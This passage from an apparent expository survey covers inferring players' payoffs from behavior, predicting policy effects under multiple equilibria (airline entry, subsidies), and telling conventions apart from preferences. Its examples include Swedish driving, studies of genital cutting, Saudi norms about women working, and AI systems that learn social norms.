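Against weaker rivals, the neural network's reward did no better than copying, and the difference was well within the variation across runs. The program that had to learn only the item's value to the bidder earned 99% of what the true reward would have earned. Its advantage came from a correct assumption about the form of the payoffs. If it had assumed the wrong auction rules, it could have produced a wrong estimate with high confidence.

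Simulations with known payoffs show that inferred payoffs can reproduce observed behavior closely and still be wrong. Goktas and colleagues generated 500 games for each of several kinds of market. In one kind, buyers spend a fixed budget on goods that can replace one another. When only the budgets were unknown, the method recovered the true parameters in every game. When the buyers' tastes were also unknown, it did so in 12% of games. Yet the observed behavior was still very nearly an equilibrium under the inferred parameters, as the combined gain from deviating averaged 0.012. The method recovered the true parameters more often in markets with a single equilibrium, in 95% of games where firms compete on quantity and 78% where they compete on price.

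The same paper fits a market model to hourly Spanish electricity prices and reports a mean squared forecasting error half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. As the paper describes the test, however, the training and test data both include 2018. Better price forecasts also don't show that the inferred preferences are right.

In a simulated zero-sum game with several states, Liao and colleagues found a similar gap. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in predicted behavior by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that theory suggests. The error in the rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7, from 2.46 to 1.44. In another test, where the equations didn't determine all the weights, the predicted behavior converged to the truth but the estimated payoffs didn't.

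Selecting the incenter reduced the error in the inferred payoffs but did not eliminate it. Cui and colleagues simulated 50 pairs of firms competing on price. The better version of their method had an average parameter error of 0.66, against 0.98 for the best existing method. If they scaled all parameter vectors to length 1, as seems likely, these errors correspond to angles of about 39 and 59 degrees between the estimated and true vectors. With three firms competing on quantity, the errors were 0.56 and 1.09. The better version assumes a property of the payoffs that, in its strict form, rules out multiple equilibria.

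### When a learned reward is good enough to act on

Someone who wants to act on a reward may not need to know it exactly. In a game between a leader and a follower, the leader might be a ranger who decides how to divide patrols between two areas, and the follower a poacher who learns the plan and responds. Bergerault and colleagues ask how much the leader loses by choosing the strategy that would be best if the learned reward were correct. They call a reward strategically identifiable if the data can make this loss as small as desired.

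To see the difficulty, suppose that the poacher's log-odds of going north are

v + p × (1 − 2 × share of patrols in the north)

where v is the extra value of the north and p is how much the poacher dislikes choosing the patrolled area. The ranger has always split patrols evenly, and the poacher goes north 73% of the time. This implies that v is 1, but p drops out of the equation. If p is 0, the ranger should always patrol the north and will catch the poacher 73% of the time. If p is 5, the same plan will catch the poacher 2% of the time, while the best plan would succeed 51% of the time. More years of even patrols would not help the ranger to tell these cases apart. An uneven plan wouldn't help either if the ranger never changed it, because it would give one equation for two unknowns.

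Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that uses responses to only one leader strategy can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half, however the leader chooses that strategy and even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore varies the strategy. After each round, it estimates the follower's reward, then picks the strategy whose response should be most informative for the next round. After K rounds the leader's loss is of the order of 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves it. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

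The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with how predictable the follower is, because followers who almost never make mistakes rarely reveal how much they dislike the actions they avoid. If the follower's largest possible payoff weights are 5 times the noise level, the formula for the warm-up length contains a factor of about 22,000. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but then the guarantee doesn't apply. The algorithm must also be given the noise level and the features that make up the follower's reward. The follower has to respond truthfully to each strategy, so a poacher who realized that the ranger was experimenting could mislead the algorithm by reacting differently for a while.

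The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated wildlife reserve, averaging results over 50 runs. It matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from responses to one fixed strategy and had the advantage of starting from a known equilibrium. They also used rewards learned from 1,600 poacher actions to plan patrols for other goals, which tests whether the rewards remain useful when the ranger's goal changes.

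## Predicting behavior after the game changes

The ranger in the last section could turn a learned reward into a patrol plan because the poacher only had to respond to whatever plan the ranger chose. If a government subsidizes one firm, though, that firm and its rivals all adjust to one another, and the new game may have several equilibria. Economists call a prediction about unobserved conditions a counterfactual. Jun and Pinkse (2016) point out that multiple equilibria can leave a counterfactual undetermined even if the researcher knows every payoff. Even if the researcher also knows how players used to choose among equilibria, the players may choose differently in the new game.

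### A subsidy for firm 1

Suppose the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 0.2 in every market it enters. From the earlier bounds, d_1 and d_2 both lie between −0.6 and −0.375, and (1 + d_1)(1 + d_2) = 0.25. Firm 1 now enters an empty market if u_1 is above −0.2, and enters against firm 2 if u_1 is above −0.2 − d_1. Firm 2's entry thresholds stay the same.

Neither firm enters when u_1 is below −0.2 and u_2 is below 0, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both enter with probability

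(1.2 + d_1)/2 × (1 + d_2)/2 = 0.0625 + 0.05 × (1 + d_2)

Since 1 + d_2 is between 0.4 and 0.625, this probability rises from 0.0625 to between 0.0825 and 0.094. The range comes entirely from not knowing the payoffs, because whenever entry by both firms is an equilibrium, it is the only one.

"Only firm 1 enters" is an equilibrium when u_1 is above −0.2 and u_2 is below −d_2. This has probability

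0.6 × (1 − d_2)/2 = 0.3 × (1 − d_2)

which is highest, at 0.480, when d_2 is −0.6. The multiplicity region has moved but still has probability d_1 × d_2 / 4. If firm 2 wins every contested market, the probability that firm 1 is alone is therefore 0.3 × (1 − d_2) − d_1 × d_2 / 4. This is lowest when d_1 is −0.6 and d_2 is −0.375, where it equals 0.4125 − 0.05625, or about 0.356. With no assumption about selection, the probability lies between 0.356 and 0.480.

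Now suppose firm 1 keeps winning the same share of contested markets as before. The markets that firm 2 wins in this way then make up the same fraction of all markets, so they drop out of the comparison. The probability that firm 1 is alone rises by

0.3 × (1 − d_2) − 0.25 × (1 − d_2) = 0.05 × (1 − d_2)

Adding this to the original 0.34375 gives a probability between 0.4125 and 0.424. The table shows what these figures mean for the 3,200 markets.

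| Outcome | Before the subsidy | After, any selection | After, same share of contested markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Both enter | 200 | 264 to 300 | 264 to 300 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 1,100 | 1,140 to 1,536 | 1,320 to 1,356 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 1,100 | 760 to 1,120 | 940 |
| Firm 1 enters, alone or not | 1,300 | 1,440 to 1,800 | 1,620 |

The prediction depends mostly on the assumption about equilibrium selection. Even if we knew that both effects were −0.5, firm 1 could be alone in anywhere from 1,240 to 1,440 markets. The widest range includes cases where firm 2 is alone in more markets than before, but only if firm 1 used to win more than four-fifths of the contested markets and now wins fewer than one in nine.

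If the shares stay the same, firm 1's total is exactly 1,620 for every pair of effects in the identified set. Because u_1 is uniform, the subsidy has the same effect as replacing the 10% of markets where firm 1's payoff is lowest, which it never enters, with an equal number where its payoff is so high that it always enters.

### Repealing the Wright Amendment

The Wright Amendment of 1979 limited flights from Dallas Love Field to Texas and some neighboring states. Ciliberto and Tamer modeled the law as a yes-or-no variable that lowers an airline's profit on the affected routes. To predict the effect of repeal, they simulated the equilibria on 93 routes out of Love Field with the law in place, then set the variable to zero and simulated them again. The simulated share of routes with no airline fell by about 64% (probably percentage points, since the figure is a difference between two probabilities).

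The table gives their intervals for three versions of the model, in percentage points.

| Version | Routes with no airline | Southwest, largest increase | Small low-cost carriers, largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' unobserved profits can be correlated | −65 to −62 | 45 to 48 | 36 to 42 |
| Unobserved profits are independent | −74 to −67 | 25 to 34 | 84 to 87 |
| Airport presence left out | −63 to −57 | 37 to 44 | 28 to 39 |

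Each interval covers the payoffs in that version's confidence region. Equilibrium selection doesn't affect the figure for routes with no airline, because an empty route is never one of several equilibria. The figures for individual airlines show the largest rise in the upper bound on the probability of seeing the airline in some market structure, with no lower bound, so they are closer to a ceiling than to a forecast.

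The intervals don't account for uncertainty about which version to use, and the first two versions disagree by more than either interval suggests. They also take each airline's route network as given. Ciliberto and Tamer therefore describe the results as a short-run response within the model, and worry that the method might overestimate the effect. As a check, they looked at Southwest's website and found that after a partial repeal in 2006 the airline had started offering connecting service between Love Field and 43 cities beyond the old limits.

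### Predicting without payoffs

Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, revisit this case with a much simpler method. To predict entry on a Love Field route after repeal, they look at how often each airline serves otherwise similar unrestricted routes. This is a decomposition method, which labor economists use to study, for example, how a higher minimum wage would change the wage distribution. The method doesn't require specifying a payoff formula or calculating equilibria.

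Such a comparison can fail in a game because players may respond to the policy in ways that the old data don't show. Canen and Song prove that the method gives the same answer as a full equilibrium model under three conditions:

- The policy changes only something that all players observe.
- The conditions it creates already exist somewhere in the data. If they don't for 10% of markets, the prediction for an airline's entry rate becomes a range 10 percentage points wide.
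- Selection is invariant. If the game has the same equilibria at given payoffs before and after the policy, players choose among them with the same probabilities.

The researcher also needs the unobserved parts of payoffs to be unrelated to the policy variable, at least among markets with the same other characteristics. In the entry example, this method could predict what would happen if firm 1 built more warehouses, because some towns are already near one. It could not predict the effect of a subsidy that no town has ever had. It also can't predict the effects of mergers, changes in the available actions, or changes in what players privately know. It doesn't predict profits or welfare.

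The full repeal took effect in 2014, so Canen and Song could compare the predictions with what airlines actually did. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of 81 Love Field routes that each airline served. The linear version of their method assumes that each characteristic has a constant effect on entry, and the flexible version, which they prefer, does not.

| Airline | Decomposition, linear | Decomposition, flexible | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change by 2015 |
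|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3 | 13 | 46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 | 17 | 50 | 46 |
| Southwest | 51 | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| United | −1 | 4 | 15 | 0 |

Both versions were close for Southwest and United, and the linear one was close for American. The flexible version's 95% interval for American runs from about 6 to 20, so it excludes the actual decline. Both versions were far off for Delta. Canen and Song suggest that Delta's merger with Northwest may be one reason, and another may be that the data count connections through Atlanta as separate routes.

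All four outcomes were within Ciliberto and Tamer's maximums, but those maximums would also have allowed American to enter nearly half the routes. The agreement behind the repeal reduced the number of gates at Love Field, so the repeal was not a clean test of either method.

### Reporting a set, or choosing a number

When the old data don't contain the new conditions, the researcher needs payoffs and a way to handle the new game's equilibria. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, report all the predictions the model allows. For each payoff value in the identified set, they draw the unobserved terms many times, compute all the equilibria of the new game for each draw, and record which outcomes are possible. They then calculate how often an outcome could happen and how often it must. In the subsidy example with both effects at −0.5, firm 1 could be alone in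 45% of markets and must be alone in 38.75%.

A researcher can use correlated equilibrium to predict behavior in the new game even after assuming Nash equilibrium to estimate the payoffs. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so the predictions allow for any rule for selecting among Nash equilibria, and linear programming can compute them quickly.

Kline and Tamer applied the method to US airline data from late 2023, with low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the other. In the small and medium-sized markets they studied, 16% had no service. The estimated ranges for this share are:

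| Change to the game | Markets with no service |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 26% |
| Low-cost carriers can't enter | 9% to 35% |
| Other airlines can't enter | 24% to 64% |
| Entry is more profitable for low-cost carriers | 3% to 17% |
| Entry is more profitable for other airlines | 1% to 12% |

The predicted range is wide even when nothing changes, because the method doesn't require the new outcomes to match the old frequencies. In the entry example without any subsidy, the identified set with unrestricted equilibrium selection allows firm 1 to be alone in 920 to 1,280 markets, although the actual number was 1,100. In the airline data, only the changes to the other airlines clearly move the share of unserved markets away from 16%. Kline and Tamer interpret the results for low-cost carriers as a sign that other airlines would replace them, but the range for that change extends to more than twice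 the current share.

Someone who needs a single number has to choose a point in the range. Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, compare several ways to do this. One is to take the midpoint. Another is to put a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over ways to divide a whole into shares) on the unknown probabilities and derive a prediction from it. A third, maximum entropy, uses the most even distribution that the bounds allow. They called maximum entropy "the least of several evils" in the 2016 version of the paper.

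The maximum entropy prediction still depends on what the researcher applies the method to. If we apply it to each contested market separately, the firms split those markets evenly, and with effects of −0.5, firm 1 is alone in 1,340 markets after the subsidy. If we apply it to the overall frequencies of the four outcomes, firm 2 gets every contested market because firm 1 is already alone more often, and firm 1 is then alone in 1,240 markets.

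### When firms look ahead

In dynamic games, computing every equilibrium is often impractical. In their study of airline networks, Victor Aguirregabiria and Chun-Yu Ho instead start from the equilibrium in the data and approximate how it would shift if payoffs changed slightly. This assumes that players do not switch to a different equilibrium when payoffs change.

In the example of the two shops deciding whether to open on Sunday, the approximation works for a small subsidy but fails for a large one. In their low equilibrium, each shop opens 4.7% of the time. If a subsidy raises the payoff from opening by 0.1, the approximation gives 5.6%, close to the exact 5.8%. If the subsidy is 0.3, the approximation gives 7.3%, but the low equilibrium disappears once the subsidy exceeds about 0.25. In the only remaining equilibrium, both shops open 99.9% of the time.

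Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, examine how much equilibrium selection matters for an entry subsidy when two identical firms can enter and leave a market over time. They started with 10,000 combinations of payoffs and other parameters for which the game had several equilibria. The game still had several equilibria for 86% of these combinations with a small subsidy, and for 53% with a subsidy four times as large.

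Usually two of the equilibria were stable mirror images of each other, with a different firm dominating the market in each. The predicted share of time with both firms active was the same across stable equilibria in at least 90% of cases, but the share of time that firm 1 was active differed by about 80 percentage points in the median case. Selection here would matter mainly to a regulator who cares which firm survives, not just how many do. If the firms weren't identical, the number of firms could depend on selection too, as it did for the motels at highway exits.

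### When several payoff functions fit the data

Besides equilibrium selection, another obstacle is that two payoff functions can fit the same behavior but imply different responses to a policy. For a single decision-maker, *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) reviews results showing that if a policy adds a known amount to the payoffs, such as a fixed fee for entering, every payoff function that fits the data predicts the same new behavior. The predictions generally differ if the policy changes the transition law (how today's actions affect tomorrow's conditions), because the potential-based shaping terms then no longer cancel.

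In a game, a rival's response has the same effect as a new transition law. Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrate this with two identical firms that decide each period whether to be active. In the true model, a monopolist earns 1.2 per period, each of two competing firms loses 1.2, and entry costs 0.2. In the alternative model, a firm's payoff is nonzero only when both firms are active. The two models produce identical behavior. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then raise the entry cost by 0.25 in each model. The table shows the probability that a firm is active in the next period.

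| Last period | Before | After, if the rival doesn't adjust (both models) | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm active | 58% | 53% | 63% | 52% |
| Only the rival active | 31% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Only this firm active | 84% | 88% | 98% | 84% |
| Both active | 60% | 64% | 69% | 61% |

The two models give the same predictions until the rival adjusts its behavior. When entry costs rise, firms in the true model become more eager to enter an empty market, because the higher cost protects a monopolist. Firms in the alternative model become less eager, because being a monopolist is worth nothing. Multiple equilibria don't explain the difference, because the predictions always use a symmetric equilibrium.

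Based on this example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that the data alone won't determine the practically relevant predictions in dynamic games. Canen and Song's method never uses payoffs, so it avoids this problem when its conditions hold. When they don't, the researcher needs either restrictions on the payoffs or the kind of variation that Liu and Lin describe. For single-agent models, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on quantities such as average welfare, and these bounds tighten as the researcher adds mild restrictions.

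### Is selection stable when policy changes?

Canen and Song argue that if a policy leaves the equilibria at given payoffs unchanged, nothing in the game explains why players would start choosing among them differently. They also note that many studies already rely on invariance, for example by always selecting the equilibrium that is best for one firm or by applying an estimated selection rule to the new game. They find the assumption most reasonable for small changes.

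The main objection comes from the idea of focal points, which Thomas Schelling introduced and Roger Myerson developed. When a game has several equilibria, anything that draws the players' attention to one of them can lead them to expect it, and that expectation is enough to make them play it. A policy change is a public event that can do this. For example, a subsidy for firm 1 might convince both firms that the government wants firm 1 in the market. With effects of −0.5, firm 1 would be alone in 1,440 markets instead of 1,340 if firm 2 then gave up every contested market. In the laboratory game, letting players announce their intentions moved most pairs from the 800-point equilibrium to the 1,000-point one.

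Canen and Song reply that their result still holds if a policy gives firms new signals to coordinate on, such as the congressional hearings about the Wright Amendment. But if the hearings led airlines to divide contested routes differently from airlines elsewhere with the same payoffs, data from other routes couldn't reveal it. Their result therefore still depends on the disputed assumption that invariance holds after the hearings.

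Predictions can also depend on past play. *Changing the Game* (2026) assumes that players keep to an established equilibrium until it stops being one. With effects of −0.5, the subsidy turns 80 markets that firm 2 used to serve alone into contested ones. If firm 2 stays in all of them, and the firms split the other 120 contested markets evenly as before, firm 1 will serve 1,300 markets alone.

Local officials may instead have always given contested markets to the firm with the higher u_i, ignoring the subsidy when they compare the firms. In that case, Firm 1 wins only 18% of the contested markets and is alone in 1,276. An even split, loyalty to the incumbent and a preference for the higher u_i all reproduce the frequencies from before the subsidy, and under each rule the subsidy doesn't change how the firm is chosen. Determining which rule is right would require data from markets that have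 already had such a subsidy.

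## Telling conventions from preferences

A prediction can also fail because the observer has mistaken a convention for a preference. If a program inferred from French traffic that French drivers prefer the right side of the road, it would wrongly predict that they would also drive on the right in England.

At least two games fit what the program saw. In a pure coordination game, the drivers only want to be on the same side:

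| | Driver 2 keeps right | Driver 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a preference game, each driver likes the right side and doesn't care what the other does:

| | Driver 2 keeps right | Driver 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers keeping right is an equilibrium in the coordination game and in the preference game, so a program with no information about collisions couldn't rule out the preference game, even though it is absurd for driving. If driver 2 moved to the left, driver 1 would follow in the coordination game but stay on the right in the preference game.

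Most real cases mix convention and preference. Suppose a driver gains b from keeping right and J from being on the same side as everyone else. If everyone keeps right, we can infer only that b + J is at least 0. The driver would follow the others to the left if J were greater than b.

### What makes a practice a convention

The usual definition of a convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. Under the conditions Smit quotes, everyone in the group conforms to the practice and expects the others to. They have roughly the same preferences, and each wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone else does. There is also an alternative practice that they would all want everyone to follow if nearly everyone else did.

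Driving on the right meets the last condition in the coordination game but not in the preference game. A convention doesn't require indifference, though. If b is 0.5 and J is 1, drivers prefer the right but would still drive on the left if everyone else did.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri classifies practices by whether people's preferences depend on what others do and on what others think they should do. The table is based on the summary by Bicchieri and Marini (2015) in *Female Genital Mutilation*.

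| Practice | Why a person follows it | Could it end if others stopped? | Could it end if others no longer expected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Their own needs or beliefs | No | No |
| Convention | Others do it | Yes | No |
| Social norm | Others do it and think one should | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary preference corresponds to a custom in this table. To tell the three apart, a researcher has to see what happens when other people's behavior or opinions differ.

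### Comparing groups, and a country that switched

The simplest test is to compare the group with one that has a different practice. If the English keep left and have the same payoffs as the French, J must be at least as large as b, so the incentive to match other drivers is at least as strong as any preference for the right. But the English might prefer the left, so the comparison requires assuming equal payoffs, as it did for the villages that hunted stags and hares.

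Sweden offers a better comparison because the same people followed both conventions. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbors drove on the right, and they seemed to like driving on the left. In a referendum in October 1955, 82.9% of valid ballots were for keeping left and 15.5% for changing, according to the Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts skrivelse nr 217* (1955). Parliament voted for the change anyway in 1963, and the country's 2 million motor vehicles moved to the right on September 3, 1967. Two months later, 57% of Swedes favored the change and 20% opposed it, according to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*.

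Baldwin acknowledges that this may be only "acceptance of the inevitable". The referendum and the poll also measured different things. In 1955 voters were comparing driving on the left with driving on the right plus the trouble of switching, which eventually cost about $120 million. By late 1967 the country had already paid that cost.

The left was the worse side for Swedes. Most of their cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers in left-hand traffic a poor view when overtaking. The economist Felix Rösel estimates, according to Popular Science, that this mismatch raised the risk of accidents by about a third, and that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. So b was positive, and Swedes still kept left because J was larger. Someone who inferred their payoffs from their driving would have gotten the sign of b wrong.

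Habit complicates the test. After the switch to driving on the right, the average driver slipped back to the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. The switch also changed the law and the road signs, so drivers had reasons to change sides other than expecting others to do so.

### Looking for jumps

If coordination is strong, nearly everyone in a group should follow a practice or nearly no one should, because a mix is unstable. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, used this idea to explain why footbinding in China lasted 1,000 years and then ended in one generation. Mackie argued that female genital cutting also persists because families want their daughters to be able to marry. Development agencies have used the theory to design programs in which many families in a community jointly and publicly declare that they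 will stop.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory in Sudan in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015). In their model, two families can arrange a marriage only if both cut their daughters or neither does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff and cutting subtracts 2, including the harm to the girl. If everyone else cuts, a family gets 8 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. If nobody else does, it gets 10 by not cutting. Cutting is the better choice only if more than 60% of the others cut. The share who cut should therefore move toward 100% in communities above that threshold and toward zero in those below it.

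To measure cutting without relying on parents' answers, Efferson and colleagues used the medical exams of girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the state of Gezira. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her childhood. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term. The analysis covers 2,265 girls.

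One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100%, and the others were spread below that, with no gap between high and low rates. A model that gave each community its own rate fitted far better than one with two types of community. It scored 269.8 against 320.1 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

A community might still contain two separate marriage pools, one of families that cut their daughters and one of families that don't. Efferson and colleagues therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practices. In every community some said yes and some said no. An expanded model with separate pools still had no stable mix. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations with cut and uncut girls. Two coexisting norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores had a single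 peak.

Bicchieri and Marini accept that cutting may not coordinate marriages in these communities, but reply that other shared expectations, such as norms about purity or fidelity, may still support the practice. Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso and raised a problem for the test. Families differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will, so an intermediate rate can be stable.

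Suppose, using the numbers above, that families also differ in the private value they place on cutting, apart from marriage, and that this value, net of the cost, is spread evenly from −20 to 20. Half the families then cut in a stable equilibrium. In a second community, where private values are 4 higher on average, 70% cut, compared with 60% if there were no marriage incentive. Coordination widens the gap between the communities but produces no jump, as in the peer-influence model when the pull of others is below its threshold. The Sudanese data therefore rule out strong coordination among similar families, but not weaker coordination among families whose private values differ.

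### What people choose and expect in private

A researcher can also observe choices that nobody else will see. People then have no disapproval to fear, and if the choice doesn't depend on matching anyone, it reflects only their preference.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. In an anonymous survey of 500 men in Riyadh, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, though one might have inferred opposition from a national survey in which only 4% had a wife who did.

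The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the researchers asked half of a national sample of about 1,500 men only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some lists included the statement about women's work and others didn't, so the difference between the average counts gives the share who agree with it. That share was 80%, compared with 82% among men asked directly. Still, a man can agree that women in general should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to.

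Researchers can measure expectations separately from preferences by rewarding people for accurately guessing what others think. In a study of men in Riyadh, run in sessions of 30, about three-quarters underestimated how many men in their session supported women working outside the home, although the average man knew 15 of the others. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated this result, but found markedly different patterns for questions about the effect on the family.

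The same approach gave a different result in Ethiopia. In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) asked 5,163 adults whether they would want a daughter or daughter-in-law cut, how many of their neighbors would, and whether neighbors would approve. Only 6.3% wanted it, and 89.7% thought others would disapprove. Of those who wanted it, only 3.1% both expected approval and thought that at least a tenth of local men or women wanted it too. Their preference therefore doesn't seem to be a response to what they think others do or expect.

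However, people were more likely to want cutting if the people they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from wanted it too. A taste can apparently spread socially without becoming a convention, although a single survey can't fully separate influence from people choosing similar friends. Ethiopia has banned the practice, so some people may have hidden their views. A 2016 study of the same population, which used indirect questions, found 22% support.

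### People who change groups

People who move between groups keep their preferences, at least at first, but face new conventions. Before 1967, Swedes who drove in Denmark drove on the right there and on the left at home. Someone with a strong preference for the left would have found it hard to switch.

Moves are less informative when they change other things too. *Blurred transitions of female genital cutting in a Norwegian Somali community* examines Somali immigrants in Norway, where the law and public opinion condemn the practice. Convention theory predicts that families who give it up will say so and persuade others. Many of those interviewed instead kept their views to themselves, and some doubted that people who spoke out against cutting were sincere. If a family stops after moving, the cause could be the law, new neighbors or a change of mind. If it continues, it may still care what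 relatives in Somalia think. People who emigrated may also have had different preferences from those who stayed.

### Changing expectations while payoffs stay fixed

The most direct test changes what people believe about others and leaves everything else alone. In Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their session supported women working. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a job phoning people from home and a better-paid one interviewing people in malls. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men supported women working.

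| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signs wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife has had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chooses the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turns up for it | 15% | 26% |

The jobs and the gift card were the same for everyone, so beliefs about other people's opinions must have caused the differences. The sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33% among men who had underestimated support, and didn't change among the others. Because these beliefs were about approval, this is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The news may also have changed some men's own opinions, but only 65 men in the sample were opposed to begin with, which is too few to tell.

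About two-thirds of the husbands still took the gift card after learning the truth. Some may have wanted the money or doubted the service, and others may have preferred that their wives stay at home. The experiment shows that expectations held back some families, but not necessarily all of them.

Experiments with language models can control expectations more tightly, because the researcher decides what each agent remembers. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

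Some names became the convention more often than others, even where single agents with no history showed no preference among them. An observer who compared many groups and found the same name in most of them would wrongly conclude that the agents preferred it. The bias came from how the agents responded to one another, so agreement between groups doesn't prove a preference, and disagreement doesn't prove a convention. The researchers also added a minority of agents who always used a different name, and a large enough minority could convert the whole group even though the points for matching stayed the same.

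Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing material about similar experiments from their training data. In their *Reply* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agreed that this is a real concern but said researchers can still study how groups of models organize themselves.

### Systems that learn from people who follow norms

An AI system that learns human values by watching behavior will see people follow many rules that do nothing for them directly, such as a dress code that neighbors enforce. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules", as opposed to important rules like those against theft or violence. A system that watched people obey the dress code and scold those who didn't might infer that they care deeply about clothes.

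Ignoring an arbitrary rule would also be a mistake, because its enforcement can show whether a group punishes offenders. Suppose a village sees one theft a year and one breach of the dress code a month. A newcomer would wait a year on average to see whether the villagers punish a thief, but only a month to see whether they punish someone who breaks the dress code. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, groups with silly rules that were not too burdensome coped better when members began to doubt that the group could still enforce its important rules.

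*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends this to agents that learn by trial and error while foraging for berries. Banning a poisonous berry helped them because the poison acted slowly and they struggled to discover the cause. When a harmless berry was banned too, they learned to enforce and obey bans faster and more reliably.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, infer norms and desires together. Their agents assume that most people comply with shared norms while pursuing their own desires. A newcomer who makes this assumption can work out the norms by watching others comply with or violate them.

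Suppose ten people walk past a tree of ripe apples and nobody picks one. If each has an independent 30% chance of not wanting an apple, the probability of this is about 6 in a million. If there is also a rule against picking, and each person has a 95% chance of obeying it, the probability is about 70%. Even an observer who had given the rule only a 1% chance beforehand would be more than 99.9% sure of it.

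But suppose the observer also gives a 1% chance to the possibility that everyone in the village dislikes these apples. That explains the behavior even better, and the probability of a rule falls to about 41%. So the model can separate norms from desires only because it assumes that norms are shared and desires are not. It also depends on several other assumptions:

- Most people comply most of the time.
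- The actual rule is among those the model considers.
- The observer knows enough about people's desires to recognize when someone is giving something up.

Other evidence can replace part of the first assumption. If the villagers buy the same apples at the market or scold a child who picks one, a rule is much more likely than a shared dislike. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses the related problem of normative competence in language models, which need to recognize the norms of the people they work with.

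### When the preference is real

Mistaking a preference for a convention can do as much harm. Groups differ in their tastes and beliefs as well as their conventions, so a difference in behavior between groups is weak evidence of a convention. A household robot that treated a family's refusal to eat pork as a local convention might start serving pork after the family moved to a town where everyone else eats it.

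Efferson and colleagues warn of this error in programs against cutting. Some families may cut because they believe their religion demands it, and they would continue even if they thought many others had stopped. In a University of Zurich summary of the study, Vogt adds that public declarations may mostly attract families who were already inclined not to cut. But the study tested no programs, and Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that it can't show one works better than another.

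People may also come to value a convention for its own sake. Efferson and colleagues assume this in their test of attitudes, which predicts that people who live under a cutting norm will come to think well of cutting. Handshakes and holiday meals are more familiar examples. In the driving model, b would then depend on how long people have followed the practice. A driver with J = 1 and b = 0.2 would follow the others to the left, but if b had grown to 1.5 after thirty years, the same driver would refuse.

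A test at that point would correctly find a preference, even though the practice began as a convention. An AI system that ignored the preference because of its origin would fail the people who now hold it. But the preference might not outlast them, because children who grew up after the practice ended might never acquire it.
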